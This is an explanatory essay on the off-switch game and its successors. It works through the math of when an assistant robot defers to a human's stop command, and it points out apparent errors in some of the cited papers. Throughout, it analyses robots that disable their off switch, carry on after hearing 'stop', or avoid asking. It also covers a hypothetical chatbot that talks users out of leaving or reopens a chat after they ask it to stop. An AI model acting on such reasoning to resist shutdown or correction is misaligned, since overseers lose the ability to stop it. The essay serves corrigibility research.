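# When a robot overrides a stop command because it models the human as irrational: the off-switch game and its successors

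## What is the off-switch game, and why does uncertainty make the robot defer?

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a machine that can choose whether a person gets to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), and a good deal of later work on AI systems and stop commands builds on it. The game has two players, a human and a robot, which stands for any AI system that assists a person. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for the human, but it does not know for certain what that is.

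The main result is that such a robot does best to leave the decision with the human, provided that the robot is uncertain and the human chooses well. If the robot is sure of its own estimate and models the human as error-prone, it does better, by the same calculation, to go ahead without asking.

### Why a machine would resist its off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the worry back to a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Some people argue that this would be easy, because a machine has no survival instinct unless somebody programs one in.

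The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the standard reply in 2008. A machine that is good at pursuing its goal needs no instinct to have a reason to stay switched on, because staying on is useful for almost any goal. Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the game, sums this up by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A coffee-fetching robot can work out that shutdown would stop it from fetching the coffee, even if it doesn't value its own existence.

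In 2015, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Nate Soares and colleagues posed the research problem of how to build corrigible agents, which tolerate or assist their programmers' attempts to alter them or turn them off. They also wanted such agents not to deceive or manipulate the programmers, to repair safety measures that break, and to preserve the programmers' control as the system evolves. One approach was to add terms to the robot's goal so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best made the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Such a robot has no reason to resist shutdown or to keep its off switch working.

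The off-switch game instead changes the robot's objective. It belongs to a family of models called assistance games (earlier, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL), in which the human and the robot share one payoff that only the human knows. As Russell describes it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the robot starts with a probability distribution over possible payoffs and updates it as the two interact. The robot learns the human's preferences without adopting them as its own. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone's morning routine. It should learn that the person sometimes wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself.

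### Three moves and a reply

Suppose the robot is considering an action whose utility for the human is U, where switching off has utility 0. If U is positive, she is better off when the robot goes ahead, and if U is negative, she is better off when it stops. The human knows U, but the robot doesn't, and she can't tell it the number. The model includes this restriction to reflect that people are bad at writing down everything they care about.

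The robot moves first and has three options:

1. **Act at once.** The robot goes ahead without giving the human the choice. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this. The payoff is U.
2. **Defer.** The robot proposes the action, waits, and does what the human then decides. The payoff is U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.
3. **Switch itself off.** The payoff is 0.

Both players receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. A robot that picks the first option bypasses the human because of what it believes about U and about how well she will judge U. It does this before she has said anything. If it defers instead, the rules require it to follow her answer. A robot that could still act after hearing a stop command would face a different calculation.

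To compare the options, the robot needs two ingredients. One is its belief, which is its probability distribution over U, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The other is a model of the human, π(U), which gives the probability that she lets the action go ahead when its true utility is U. Acting at once then has an expected utility of E[U], which is just μ. Switching off has 0. Deferring pays U whenever she says yes and nothing when she says no, so its expected utility is E[π(U)U]. The deference incentive Δ is the value of deferring minus the value of the best alternative:

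Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

The robot defers when Δ is positive. When Δ is negative, it acts at once if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative.

### The hotel, and the theorem behind it

In the first case, the human is rational and says yes exactly when the action is good for her. In symbols, π(U) = 1 when U ≥ 0, and π(U) = 0 when U < 0.

Russell illustrates this with a personal assistant called Robbie, who is considering an expensive hotel for his user, Harriet. Robbie has only a vague idea of how she will feel about the hotel and its price, so his belief about U is uniform from −40 to 60, with an average of 10. If his only choices were to book or drop the plan, he would book, with a 40 percent risk of making her unhappy.

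If Robbie asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Harriet likes the idea and says yes. In that case, U lies between 0 and 60, with an average of 30. If she says no, the payoff is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for booking outright, so Δ is 8. This gain comes entirely from the bad bookings that Harriet vetoes. There is a 40 percent chance that booking would be a mistake, with an average loss to Harriet of 20, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

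Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generalises the example. If the human is rational, Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes. If the robot's belief also puts some probability on U being positive and some on U being negative, Δ is strictly positive, so deferring is better than both alternatives.

The proof is short. Subtracting the larger of two numbers from something gives the smaller of the two differences, so the formula for Δ can take this form:

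Δ = min{ E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)] }

The first term is what the robot gains by deferring instead of acting at once, and the second is what it gains by deferring instead of switching itself off. For a rational human, 1 − π(U) is zero except where U is negative, and π(U) is zero except where U is positive or zero. The terms become:

Δ = min{ Pr(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0], Pr(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0] }

Read from left to right, these are the expected harm that her veto prevents and the expected benefit that her approval lets through. Neither can be negative, which proves the first part. If both signs of U have some probability, neither can be zero, which proves the second. (In the hotel example the two terms are 8 and 18, and the smaller one is the Δ of 8 from before.)

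The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the belief or require the robot to be very uncertain. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, reworks the hotel example with a belief that runs from −10 to 90, so that the robot is 90 percent sure the booking is welcome. Booking outright has an expected value of 40, and asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the robot still asks, though it expects to gain only half a unit by doing so.

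The theorem guarantees the sign of Δ but not its size. If the robot's belief is normal (bell-shaped) with a mean of 10, Δ is about 4 when the standard deviation is 20, about 0.8 when it is 10, and about 0.04 when it is 5. So as a robot grows more confident that an action is good, its incentive to defer stays positive but shrinks to almost nothing. Russell notes that Harriet's time is valuable too, so a sensible model would include a penalty for interrupting her. Robbie would still ask in the original hotel example as long as the penalty was less than 8, but in Neth's version any penalty above 0.5 makes him book without asking.

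Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a classic theorem in decision theory, which says that the expected value of information is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good gave a well-known proof in 1967. Someone who has to choose now takes the option with the best average payoff. If they could first learn a fact without reducing any payoff, they could pick the best option given that fact. The option that looked best beforehand would still be available, so on average they can't do worse by learning first. In the hotel case, the fact is Harriet's answer. After a yes the best move is to book, worth 30, and after a no it is to drop the plan, worth 0, which averages out at 18 again.

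The game differs from Good's setting in one respect: the human makes the final choice, instead of the robot choosing after it hears the answer. If the human is rational, this makes no difference, since she does exactly what the robot would do if it learned the sign of U. Neth points out that the analogy fails once her signals can mislead, because learning from her answer is then no longer the same as obeying it.

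### Why uncertainty alone is not enough

A robot needs more than doubt about its goal to be safe to switch off. Suppose the off switch is triggered at random, and the robot survives to act with a fixed probability p that is independent of U. The expected utility of waiting is then pμ, while the best alternative is worth μ or 0, whichever is larger. Since p is at most 1, waiting is never strictly better. In the hotel example, letting a coin decide is worth 5, and booking outright is worth 10.

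That calculation does not depend on the standard deviation σ, so the robot gains nothing by waiting for lightning, however uncertain it is about U. The same is generally true in a Markov decision process, the textbook model of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward. If the agent cannot learn more about the reward, it can replace the uncertain value with the average and behave in exactly the same way. Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this replacement is no longer legitimate once further evidence about the objective might arrive. The human pressing the switch is such evidence, but only because she is more likely to press it when the action is bad.

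So the robot has to treat the press as information. It also has to have something left to learn. Suppose it is certain that U has some particular value u. The expectations disappear, and the formula for Δ reduces to uπ(u) − max{u, 0}. That leaves two cases:

- If u is positive, Δ = −u(1 − π(u)).
- If u is negative, Δ = uπ(u).

Neither expression can be greater than zero. The first equals zero only if the human is sure to say yes to the good action, and the second only if she is sure to say no to the bad one. So for a robot that is certain of U, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational (the paper's Corollary 1). Strictly, she only has to be right about the one value of U that the robot believes in. Even with a rational human, deferring only ties with not asking, so any drawback to asking, however small, would make not asking better.

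Equation 4 in the paper appears to have its two cases swapped. It gives −U(1 − π(U)) for negative U and Uπ(U) for positive U, both of which are zero or more for every human, reliable or not. If the equation were correct, a robot that was certain of U could never lose anything by deferring, and the corollary would be false. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), prints the cases in the order derived here. The apparent error does not affect the corollary.

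The case of certainty includes any robot with a fixed goal, the kind that Omohundro worried about, because such a robot takes its own estimate of U as given. Suppose it is certain that an action is worth 10 to the human, and expects her to give the right answer 95 percent of the time. Deferring is then worth 9.5, so the robot acts without asking. It believes that bypassing the switch benefits her, because it expects her mistakes to lose her 0.5 on average.

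Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even a robot that knows exactly what the human wants may need an off switch, because the two can have different information about the world. The robot may lack some key fact and choose an action that she knows would be disastrous.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds the same pattern in a richer version of the game. The human first sends the robot a signal about her preferences, and the robot uses a machine learning model to estimate her utilities from it. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If she is only boundedly rational, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave the switch alone.

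### Humans who make mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button, and there are two common ways to model this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational) human, who usually chooses the better option and errs more often when little is at stake. She lets an action worth U go ahead with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where the irrationality parameter β sets the amount of noise. At β = 0 she chooses perfectly, and as β goes to infinity her choice becomes a coin flip. With β at 10, she wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 48 percent of the time, an action worth 10 about 27 percent of the time, and an action worth 60 only about once in 400. (Some papers, including Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, use β for the inverse, so that a high β means a reliable human.) *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017)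 instead considers a human who picks the better option with some probability p. In the simplest version, her error rate ε = 1 − p is the same whatever the stakes. How much error a robot will tolerate before it stops deferring depends on both its uncertainty and which of these models it uses for the human.

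## How irrational must the human seem before the robot bypasses the off switch?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with nobody else on board. They think the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because doing so would be irresponsible. The car already has a clear goal, which is to drive safely to the school. Something might be wrong with its driving, but a toddler would struggle to understand what, let alone respond sensibly. They add that the argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the passenger's limited ability to reason.

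The robot compares its own confidence with the reliability it attributes to the human, and age doesn't enter the calculation. Few people would object to how this car treats the toddler, but a robot would treat an adult the same way if the adult seemed unreliable enough. This is an override in the first sense of the word, because the robot acts without giving the human the choice.

### Two terms that pull against each other

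Suppose the robot's belief about U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human is noisily rational, so she lets an action go ahead with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). Theorem 2 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues splits the deference incentive into two parts:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction)

A correction is an answer from the human that goes against the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot's best guess is to act, so a correction is a stop. If μ is negative, its best guess is to switch itself off, so a correction is a go-ahead.

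The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they were unrelated to U. For example, if lightning switched the robot off as often as the human does, the average loss per strike would be μ.

The first term measures the benefit of the human's decision depending on how good the action is, rather than being random. The slope of her policy, π′(U), is how quickly her probability of saying yes rises as the action gets better. The term is the average of this slope over the robot's belief, multiplied by the belief's variance σ². The wider the belief, the more her answers can help separate good actions from bad ones.

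The derivation takes two lines. For a normal variable, E[U·f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)] for any smooth function f. With π in place of f, this gives the value of deferring, μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. If μ is positive, subtract μ, the value of acting at once, and what remains is σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]). If μ is negative, there is nothing to subtract, because switching off is worth 0. (The proof in the paper assigns these two cases the wrong way round, the same slip as in its Equation 4. The theorem itself is right.)

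In Russell's hotel example, the robot's belief is uniform from −40 to 60, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 28.9. The calculation here uses a normal belief with the same mean and standard deviation, and a human with β = 10. She stops the booking about 38 percent of the time. Random stops at that rate would lower the expected value by 3.8. Subtracting that from the first term, about 9.4, gives a Δ of about 5.6, so the robot asks. With a perfectly rational human, Δ would be 7.2, so her noise reduces the robot's incentive to ask by less than a quarter. This and later hotel calculations apply the papers' formulas to Russell's numbers, and the results don't appear in the papers unless a source is named.

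For a noisily rational human, the slope equals π(1 − π)/β. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the slope is small when β is large, because her answers then depend little on U, and when her answers are predictable. If she almost always presses the switch, for example, π(1 − π) is close to zero, so the robot has little reason to ask her.

The theorem also holds for smooth policies of other shapes. If the average slope is negative, meaning the human tends to approve worse actions more readily than better ones, then Δ is negative and more uncertainty in the robot makes deferring even worse.

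### The exact boundary

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the line where Δ is zero but gave no simple formula for it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found one. With a normal belief and a noisily rational human, the robot defers if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

At equality it is indifferent. Turned round, the formula gives the largest β the robot will tolerate, which is σ²/(2|μ|).

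Agrawal and colleagues prove this by rewriting Δ as the average of an antisymmetric function under a shifted normal distribution. The average is zero exactly when the shifted mean is zero. There is another route, not in their paper, that makes it easier to see why the boundary is where it is. Take μ positive, and suppose for a moment that the robot knew the size of U but not its sign. Two probabilities then matter:

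- Acting would be a mistake if U were negative. Under a normal belief, this has probability 1/(1 + exp(2μ|U|/σ²)).
- The human would give the wrong answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(|U|/β)).

The robot's reliability and the human's are the same function of the stakes with different constants. The constant is 2μ/σ² for the robot's guess and 1/β for the human's answer, and whichever has the larger constant is more reliable at every level of stakes. They are equally reliable when μ = σ²/(2β), which is the boundary of Agrawal and colleagues.

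For the robot to bypass the off switch, the human only has to seem less reliable than the robot's own best guess, not irrational in any absolute sense. The better the robot thinks its guess is, the less irrational she has to seem.

With σ at 28.9 and μ at 10, the robot still defers to the human for any β up to about 41.7. At that limit she is very noisy, wrongly stopping a booking worth 10 about 44 percent of the time and one worth 60 about 19 percent of the time. Averaged over the robot's belief about the booking's value, 36 percent of her answers are wrong, the same as the probability that booking without asking would be a mistake.

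If μ rises to 40 and σ stays the same, as in Neth's more confident version of the hotel example, the limit drops to about 10.4. A human at this limit wrongly stops a booking worth 60 only 0.3 percent of the time, and about 8 percent of her answers are wrong overall. The robot would therefore consult a person with β = 20 about the first hotel but not the second, although she is equally rational about both. Asking her about the second would lower the robot's expected utility by about 2.6.

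Because σ is squared, doubling it quadruples the limit on β, the noise the robot will tolerate, while doubling μ halves that limit. At μ = 0 the robot has no preference either way and will defer to anyone whose noise is finite. As σ approaches zero, which is the case of certainty described earlier, the limit does too, unless μ is also zero.

Designers can easily build that last case by accident, because many machine learning models produce a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot received 30 noisy comparisons from a simulated human, estimated her utilities from them, and then chose whether to act, defer or do nothing. When the robot used a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred. It sometimes deferred when it used any of three methods that tracked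 uncertainty, and the choice among the three made relatively little difference.

Beyond the boundary, the robot acts without asking if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative. Agrawal and colleagues show that flipping the sign of the whole belief leaves Δ unchanged, as long as the human is as likely to approve an action worth 10 as to stop one worth −10. Whether it acts or switches itself off, the robot fails to defer to the human, but a robot that shuts down too readily only misses a chance to help. The toddler's car, by contrast, has a positive μ, a low σ and a high β, so it goes ahead with something that nobody has approved.

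Agrawal and colleagues wanted the formula in order to study groups of robots, and they found that robots that would each defer when alone may not defer in a group. In their example, each of two robots runs an advertising campaign and expects the other's to lose money. Both launch without asking the manager, who might otherwise choose to run only the other robot's campaign.

### Any belief, and errors of other shapes

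The boundary depends on a bell-shaped belief and a particular curve for the human's mistakes. Wängberg and colleagues object that neither is usually a natural assumption, and they try to do without both. They represent an error-prone human as a rational player whose goal is drawn at random. With some probability she maximises her true utility, and otherwise its negative. That gives four situations, since the action can be good or bad and the human can be right or wrong about it. The two players agree when she is right, but when she is wrong they are opponents in a zero-sum game, even though the robot is still trying to help her.

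*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* calls the utility-minimising human counterintuitive. That is certainly true psychologically, since hardly anyone sets out to get the worst result. But the human's motive doesn't affect the robot's calculation, because with only two options, choosing the worse one is the same event as making a mistake.

Wängberg and colleagues then reduce the robot's decision to five numbers:

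- p, the probability that the action is good for the human;
- g, its average benefit when it is good;
- l, its average harm when it is bad, written as a positive number;
- r₊, the probability that she approves a good action;
- r₋, the probability that she stops a bad one.

It is worth deriving the condition afresh, because the theorem, the corollary and the proof in the paper don't agree with one another. If the robot defers, it gains g whenever the action is good and she approves it, and it loses l whenever the action is bad and she fails to stop it. So the three options are worth:

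- Deferring: p·r₊·g − (1 − p)(1 − r₋)·l
- Acting at once: p·g − (1 − p)·l
- Switching off: 0

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that deferring beats acting when

(1 − p)·r₋·l > p·(1 − r₊)·g

Deferring to the human beats acting without asking when the expected harm prevented by her correct stops exceeds the expected benefit lost to her wrong ones. Deferring also has to beat switching off, which it does when p·r₊·g > (1 − p)(1 − r₋)·l.

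The theorem as printed has r₋ where 1 − r₋ should be, so it counts a loss when the human correctly stops a bad action. In the hotel example with a perfectly rational human, this would make deferring worth 10, the same as booking outright, instead of 18. The corollary's condition for preferring to act can never hold, because both of its terms are zero or negative, so it implies that no human could be irrational enough for the robot to bypass the off switch. The last lines of the theorem's proof have the correct formula.

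In the hotel example, p is 0.6, g is 30 and l is 20. If the human gives the wrong answer at the same error rate ε whatever the stakes, deferring is worth 0.6(1 − ε)·30 − 0.4ε·20, or 18 − 26ε. Booking outright is worth 10. The robot therefore books without asking once ε exceeds 8/26, or about 31 percent.

When μ is positive, the 8 generalizes to the harm that a perfect human would prevent, and the 26 to the average absolute value of U. The limit on a fixed error rate is always the first divided by the second. It can't exceed one half, and it falls towards zero as the robot becomes sure that the action is good. In Neth's version of the hotel example, it is about 1.2 percent.

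Wängberg and colleagues describe their result as a complete characterisation for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary irrationality, which is too strong. The formula multiplies the human's success rate by the average benefit, which is only right if her chance of error doesn't depend on how large the benefit is. A noisily rational human breaks this condition because her mistakes fall mostly on actions that hardly matter. In the normal version of the hotel example, with β at 41.7, exactly on the boundary, deferring is worth 10, the same as booking. The five numbers put it at about 8.4, so a robot that relied on them would override. Weighting each of her answers by what was at stake can repair the formula, but then the robot has to know how her errors vary with the stakes.

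### Which mistakes count

Two people who are wrong equally often can get quite different treatment, depending on where their mistakes fall.

Whether the robot should defer depends on which kind of mistake the human makes, as well as how often she makes it. In the hotel example, suppose Harriet stops every bad booking but also wrongly stops a fraction ε of the good ones. Deferring is then worth 18 − 18ε, so the robot stops asking when ε passes 44 percent, because deferring is then worth less than the 10 it gets by booking without asking. If she instead approves every good booking but lets through a fraction ε of the bad ones, deferring is worth 18 − 8ε, which never falls below 10. Even if she misses every bad booking, the result is the same as if the robot had booked without asking.

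This holds whenever μ is positive. Missed stops alone can never push the robot into an override, because the worst they can do is return it to what it would have done anyway. (When μ is negative the roles swap. Wrong stops are then harmless to the robot's incentive, and wrong approvals can make it switch itself off without asking.)

This result is awkward for the human. A missed stop allows harm, while a wrong stop only loses a benefit, yet a robot that leans towards acting bypasses people because of their wrong stops. A supervisor who reaches for the switch at the first sign of trouble gives such a robot more reason to bypass her than one who approves everything without looking.

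*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a human who approves a good plan 90 percent of the time and mistakenly orders a shutdown the other 10 percent. The essay gives no payoffs, but we can use those from the two hotel examples. If she makes no other mistakes, asking is worth 16.2 in Russell's version, and the robot asks. In Neth's version, asking is worth about 36.5 and booking is worth 40, so the robot books without asking.

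The robot's tolerance for error also depends on whether the human errs less when the stakes are higher. With a normal belief and μ at 10, the robot defers to a noisily rational human who is wrong up to 36 percent of the time on average, but the limit is only about 30 percent if the error rate is fixed. (The 31 percent above was for the uniform belief.) At μ = 40 the two limits are about 8 percent and 2.6 percent, so the more confident robot tolerates about three times as many errors from the noisily rational human. The average loss from her mistakes is at most about 0.28β at any level of stakes, because she almost never errs when the stakes are high enough. A person who errs 10 percent of the time regardless of the stakes loses 6 on average when 60 is at stake, and 600 when 6,000 is.

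The two models also lead to different behaviour when the stakes rise. Multiplying every utility in the example by ten leaves the limit on a fixed error rate at 31 percent, so the robot treats the human exactly as before. The limit on β becomes ten times as large while the human's own β stays the same, so a robot that models her as noisily rational becomes much more willing to defer. A designer who chooses this second model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

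*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* has a still more favourable version, in which the human can't tell apart two options with close utilities but otherwise never errs. Even a robot that is certain of U loses nothing by deferring to her if the difference is large enough for her to see. With ordinary noise, a certain robot always loses something by deferring.

People may not judge better when more is at stake. The toddler's judgement doesn't improve when the car is about to crash. Wängberg and colleagues mention millisecond stock trading, where a person can't process the data in time however much money is involved. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* makes a similar argument about long plans. It is much harder to judge a plan with many steps, each depending on what happened before, than to judge whether a robot should pick up a mug. The essay concludes that errors will grow with the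 size of the plan, and that a robot which knows this will be increasingly willing to disregard shutdown commands. It doesn't measure how fast the errors grow, but if important decisions also tend to be complicated, the noisily rational model makes deference look safer than it is.

The essay's remedy is to ask the human only about short, simple steps, which requires asking very often. It also warns against the shortcut of having the robot assume that she is rational. That assumption would preserve deference, but if she approved a plan with a subtly harmful consequence, the robot would take her approval as proof that the consequence was good for her and act on that belief later.

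A human can also be steadily biased, consistently applying the wrong standard. Suppose Harriet approves a booking only if it is worth more than c, perhaps because she dislikes spending money and later enjoys the hotel more than she expected. Deferring is then worth (3600 − c²)/200. This falls to 10 when c reaches 40, and beyond that the robot books without asking. At that point she is rejecting two thirds of the good bookings, whereas the robot would tolerate only 44 percent if her wrong stops were random. It tolerates more here because she rejects the least valuable of the good bookings, so each mistake loses less value.

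A bias towards leniency gives the same formula. If she approves anything worth more than −c, deferring is worth (3600 − c²)/200. Raising c above 40 changes nothing, because no booking in the robot's belief is worth less than −40, so she never becomes lenient enough for the robot to bypass her.

For the original hotel, with its uniform belief, the limits are:

| How the human errs | Value of deferring | When the robot books without asking |
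|---|---|---|
| Wrong at a fixed rate ε | 18 − 26ε | ε above 31% |
| Wrongly stops a fraction ε of good bookings | 18 − 18ε | ε above 44% |
| Lets through a fraction ε of bad bookings | 18 − 8ε | Never |
| Noisily rational | Falls as β rises | β above about 43 |
| Approves only above a bar c | (3600 − c²)/200 | c above 40 |
| Approves anything above −c | (3600 − c²)/200 | Never |

These limits all concern the human as the robot models her, and some of what the robot counts as her error may not be her error. In Neth's example, a noisy channel sometimes turns her "yes" into a "no" before the robot receives it. Harriet may be perfectly rational, but ε still rises, because the robot's calculation depends only on how well the answer it receives matches U.

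*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a human who must choose between options she can't rank will look boundedly rational to the robot, even if there is nothing wrong with her reasoning. For example, she may be unable to rank a job with more money against a job with more free time, yet not consider them equally good. If she has to choose, she may pick one today and the other next week. Benavoli and colleagues add that the usual way of collecting preferences to train language models forces this kind of choice, since the person has to pick one of two answers and can't say that she is unable to compare them. A robot that fitted a single β to such choices would treat her reversals as noise and set β too high. By the formula of Agrawal and colleagues, it would then need less confidence to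 stop deferring to her.

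## What does the robot do with a stop command it has already heard?

A robot can override a person by acting without giving her the choice, as the toddler's car does, or by hearing her say "stop" and carrying on. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allows only the first, because a robot that defers has to follow her answer.

Later models also let the robot disobey. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) includes one robot decision before the human's request and another after it. Its example is a future chatbot whose training rewards it for the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot can steer the conversation beforehand so that the user doesn't want to leave, and if the user still asks to stop, it can open a new chat window and continue.

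Carey and Everitt define obedience as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Here H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means the system and any subagents have shut down. The "do" means somebody imposes the request from outside, even in situations where the user would never have made it. They also define a weaker version that covers only requests that arise without this intervention. A chatbot that talked every user out of asking it to shut down would satisfy the weaker version, because no request would ever arise.

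In Benavoli and colleagues' game, the human also gives the command before the robot moves. Her message includes whether she wants the robot to shut down, and one of the robot's four possible actions is to block the shutdown.

### One condition for bypassing and ignoring

In the one-shot game, a robot that would ignore a stop command is also a robot that would avoid receiving one. Suppose μ is zero or positive, so that the best alternative to deferring is to act at once. Then Δ is −E[(1 − π(U))U], by the formula given earlier. Since 1 − π(U) is the probability that the human says "stop" when the action is worth U, this becomes:

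Δ = −Pr(stop) × E[U | stop]

The last factor is the robot's estimate of the action after it has heard "stop" and taken it into account. Δ is negative exactly when that estimate is positive. So the robot bypasses the switch exactly when it would still think the action good after hearing her say no. This holds for any belief and any pattern of human error. (When μ is negative, Δ = Pr(go) × E[U | go], and the robot switches itself off without asking if even a "go ahead" wouldn't change its mind.)

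In Russell's hotel example, suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. She says "stop" 42 percent of the time, and after a "stop" Robbie's estimate falls from 10 to about −12.9. He would then agree with her, so he is willing to ask, and Δ is 0.42 × 12.9, or 5.4. As her error rate rises, a "stop" lowers his estimate less, until at the 31 percent limit found earlier it only falls to zero.

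This matters for how people build the switch. Suppose two robots have the same belief and the same low opinion of the human's judgement. One has a switch that cuts its power, so a stop takes effect whatever the robot thinks of it. The other receives the stop as a message and then decides what to do. If both would still favour the action after a stop command, the first robot has a reason to keep the human away from the switch beforehand, while the second can let her give the command and then carry on. The power switch therefore helps only if the robot can't interfere with it before she uses it.

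The condition can fail if the robot has another source of evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their model, in which the human's answer is the only evidence. Otherwise, the robot might disable its switch, learn from the other source, and then decide. In the example above, deferring to Harriet is worth 15.4. Suppose Robbie could instead disable the switch, read her old hotel reviews, and judge from them with a 5 percent error rate. That would be worth 16.7, so he would disable the switch, even though a "stop" from her would have changed his mind. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the robot's sources of information as well as on how well calibrated it is.

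### Listening to Harriet without deferring to her

Neth makes the gap between hearing an answer and following it the centre of his criticism. In his more confident version of the hotel example, the belief runs from −10 to 90. With probability ε, the answer that reaches the robot is misleading: a "no" when Harriet wants the hotel, or a "yes" when she doesn't. Deferring then pays 45 on average when she wants the hotel and the robot hears "yes", and loses 5 on average when she doesn't want it and the robot hears "yes" anyway:

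0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking outright is worth 40, which gives the limit of about 1.2 percent mentioned earlier (0.5/41).

Suppose ε is 2 percent and the robot hears "no". By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she wants the hotel falls from 90 percent to about 16 percent. The robot now believes that she very probably means what she said, but it books anyway, because a good booking is worth 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5. With those payoffs, booking is the better choice whenever the chance that she wants the hotel is above 10 percent.

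Neth says that a robot can stop deferring at any error rate above zero if it is confident enough. For example, if its belief about the action's value ran from −1 to 99, one misleading answer in about 9,800 would be enough.

Designers could repair a bad microphone, but people also lie about what they want, deceive themselves, or send misleading signals for strategic reasons. Neth thinks an advanced AI system will give these possibilities some weight, and he doubts that designers could hard-wire it to ignore them. A system with no concept of a misleading signal would do badly at tasks that need an accurate picture of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, and he thinks people would be unlikely to use it for critical work.

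This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because a robot that defers gives up the option to book after a "no", while one that only listens keeps it. At ε = 0.02, Neth finds that deferring is worth slightly less than 40 (39.68 by the formula above) and listening is worth exactly 40, because a robot that only listens will book regardless of the answer.

So a robot of this kind is willing to listen to Harriet, but it gains nothing by doing so. Because she can give only two answers, listening is never worth more than the best of deferring, acting and switching off, unless her answers are systematically backwards. Once the robot has stopped deferring, her answer won't change what it does, so if answering takes her any effort, the robot does better not to ask. Neth calls an incentive to listen without a guarantee of obedience "cold comfort".

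An anonymous referee objected to Neth that if the robot really is unsure it will learn what Harriet wants, it shouldn't always defer to her. Neth agrees that the robot is acting rationally given its own beliefs, and that this looks acceptable from outside if its prior is reasonable, though a robot with a strange prior would reason the same way. The arithmetic supports the objection, but the objection is a weaker argument for building such a robot, because in the 2 percent case the robot expects to gain only 0.32 for Harriet by ignoring her, on a booking it values at 40.

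A referee also asked whether failures to defer might be too rare to worry about. Neth answers that a single failure could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible. He borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, and imagines a robot confident enough to carry it out without asking. He also sees no good reason to think failures would be rare, given how common misleading signals are. But he doesn't estimate how common those signals are, and his 1.2 percent figure comes from a belief he chose as an illustration.

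### Robots that would rather not know

Neth also argues that some robots won't choose to learn. Good's proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, has a precise probability for everything, and is certain that it will update those probabilities correctly. If any of these assumptions fails, free information can have negative value.

Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) describes a version that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed. The agent starts with the value of the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r(p) of its probability p. If r(p) = p², a 50 percent chance of doing better gets a weight of only 0.25.

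Their example is a lottery with 100 tickets. The safe option pays $1,000 on every ticket. The risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. With the p² rule and utility equal to money, the risky option is worth about 990, so the agent chooses the safe one. If she learned that her ticket was between 1 and 11, the risky option would be worth about 1,650 and she would switch. On the other tickets, both options pay the same. Finding out whether her ticket is between 1 and 11 therefore leads to the same payoffs as taking the risky option. She currently thinks that option is worse, so she prefers not to find out.

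The hotel example can produce the same effect. In one version, the robot uses the p² rule and has Neth's belief from −10 to 90, and Harriet is wrong 3 percent of the time. The robot values booking outright at 23.3 and deferring at 22.8, so it books without asking. If it heard a "no", it would value the booking at −4.4 and drop it. The robot therefore bypasses Harriet even though it would not ignore her "no", and it avoids asking because it expects to obey. An ordinary expected-utility robot with the same belief would book even after hearing the "no".

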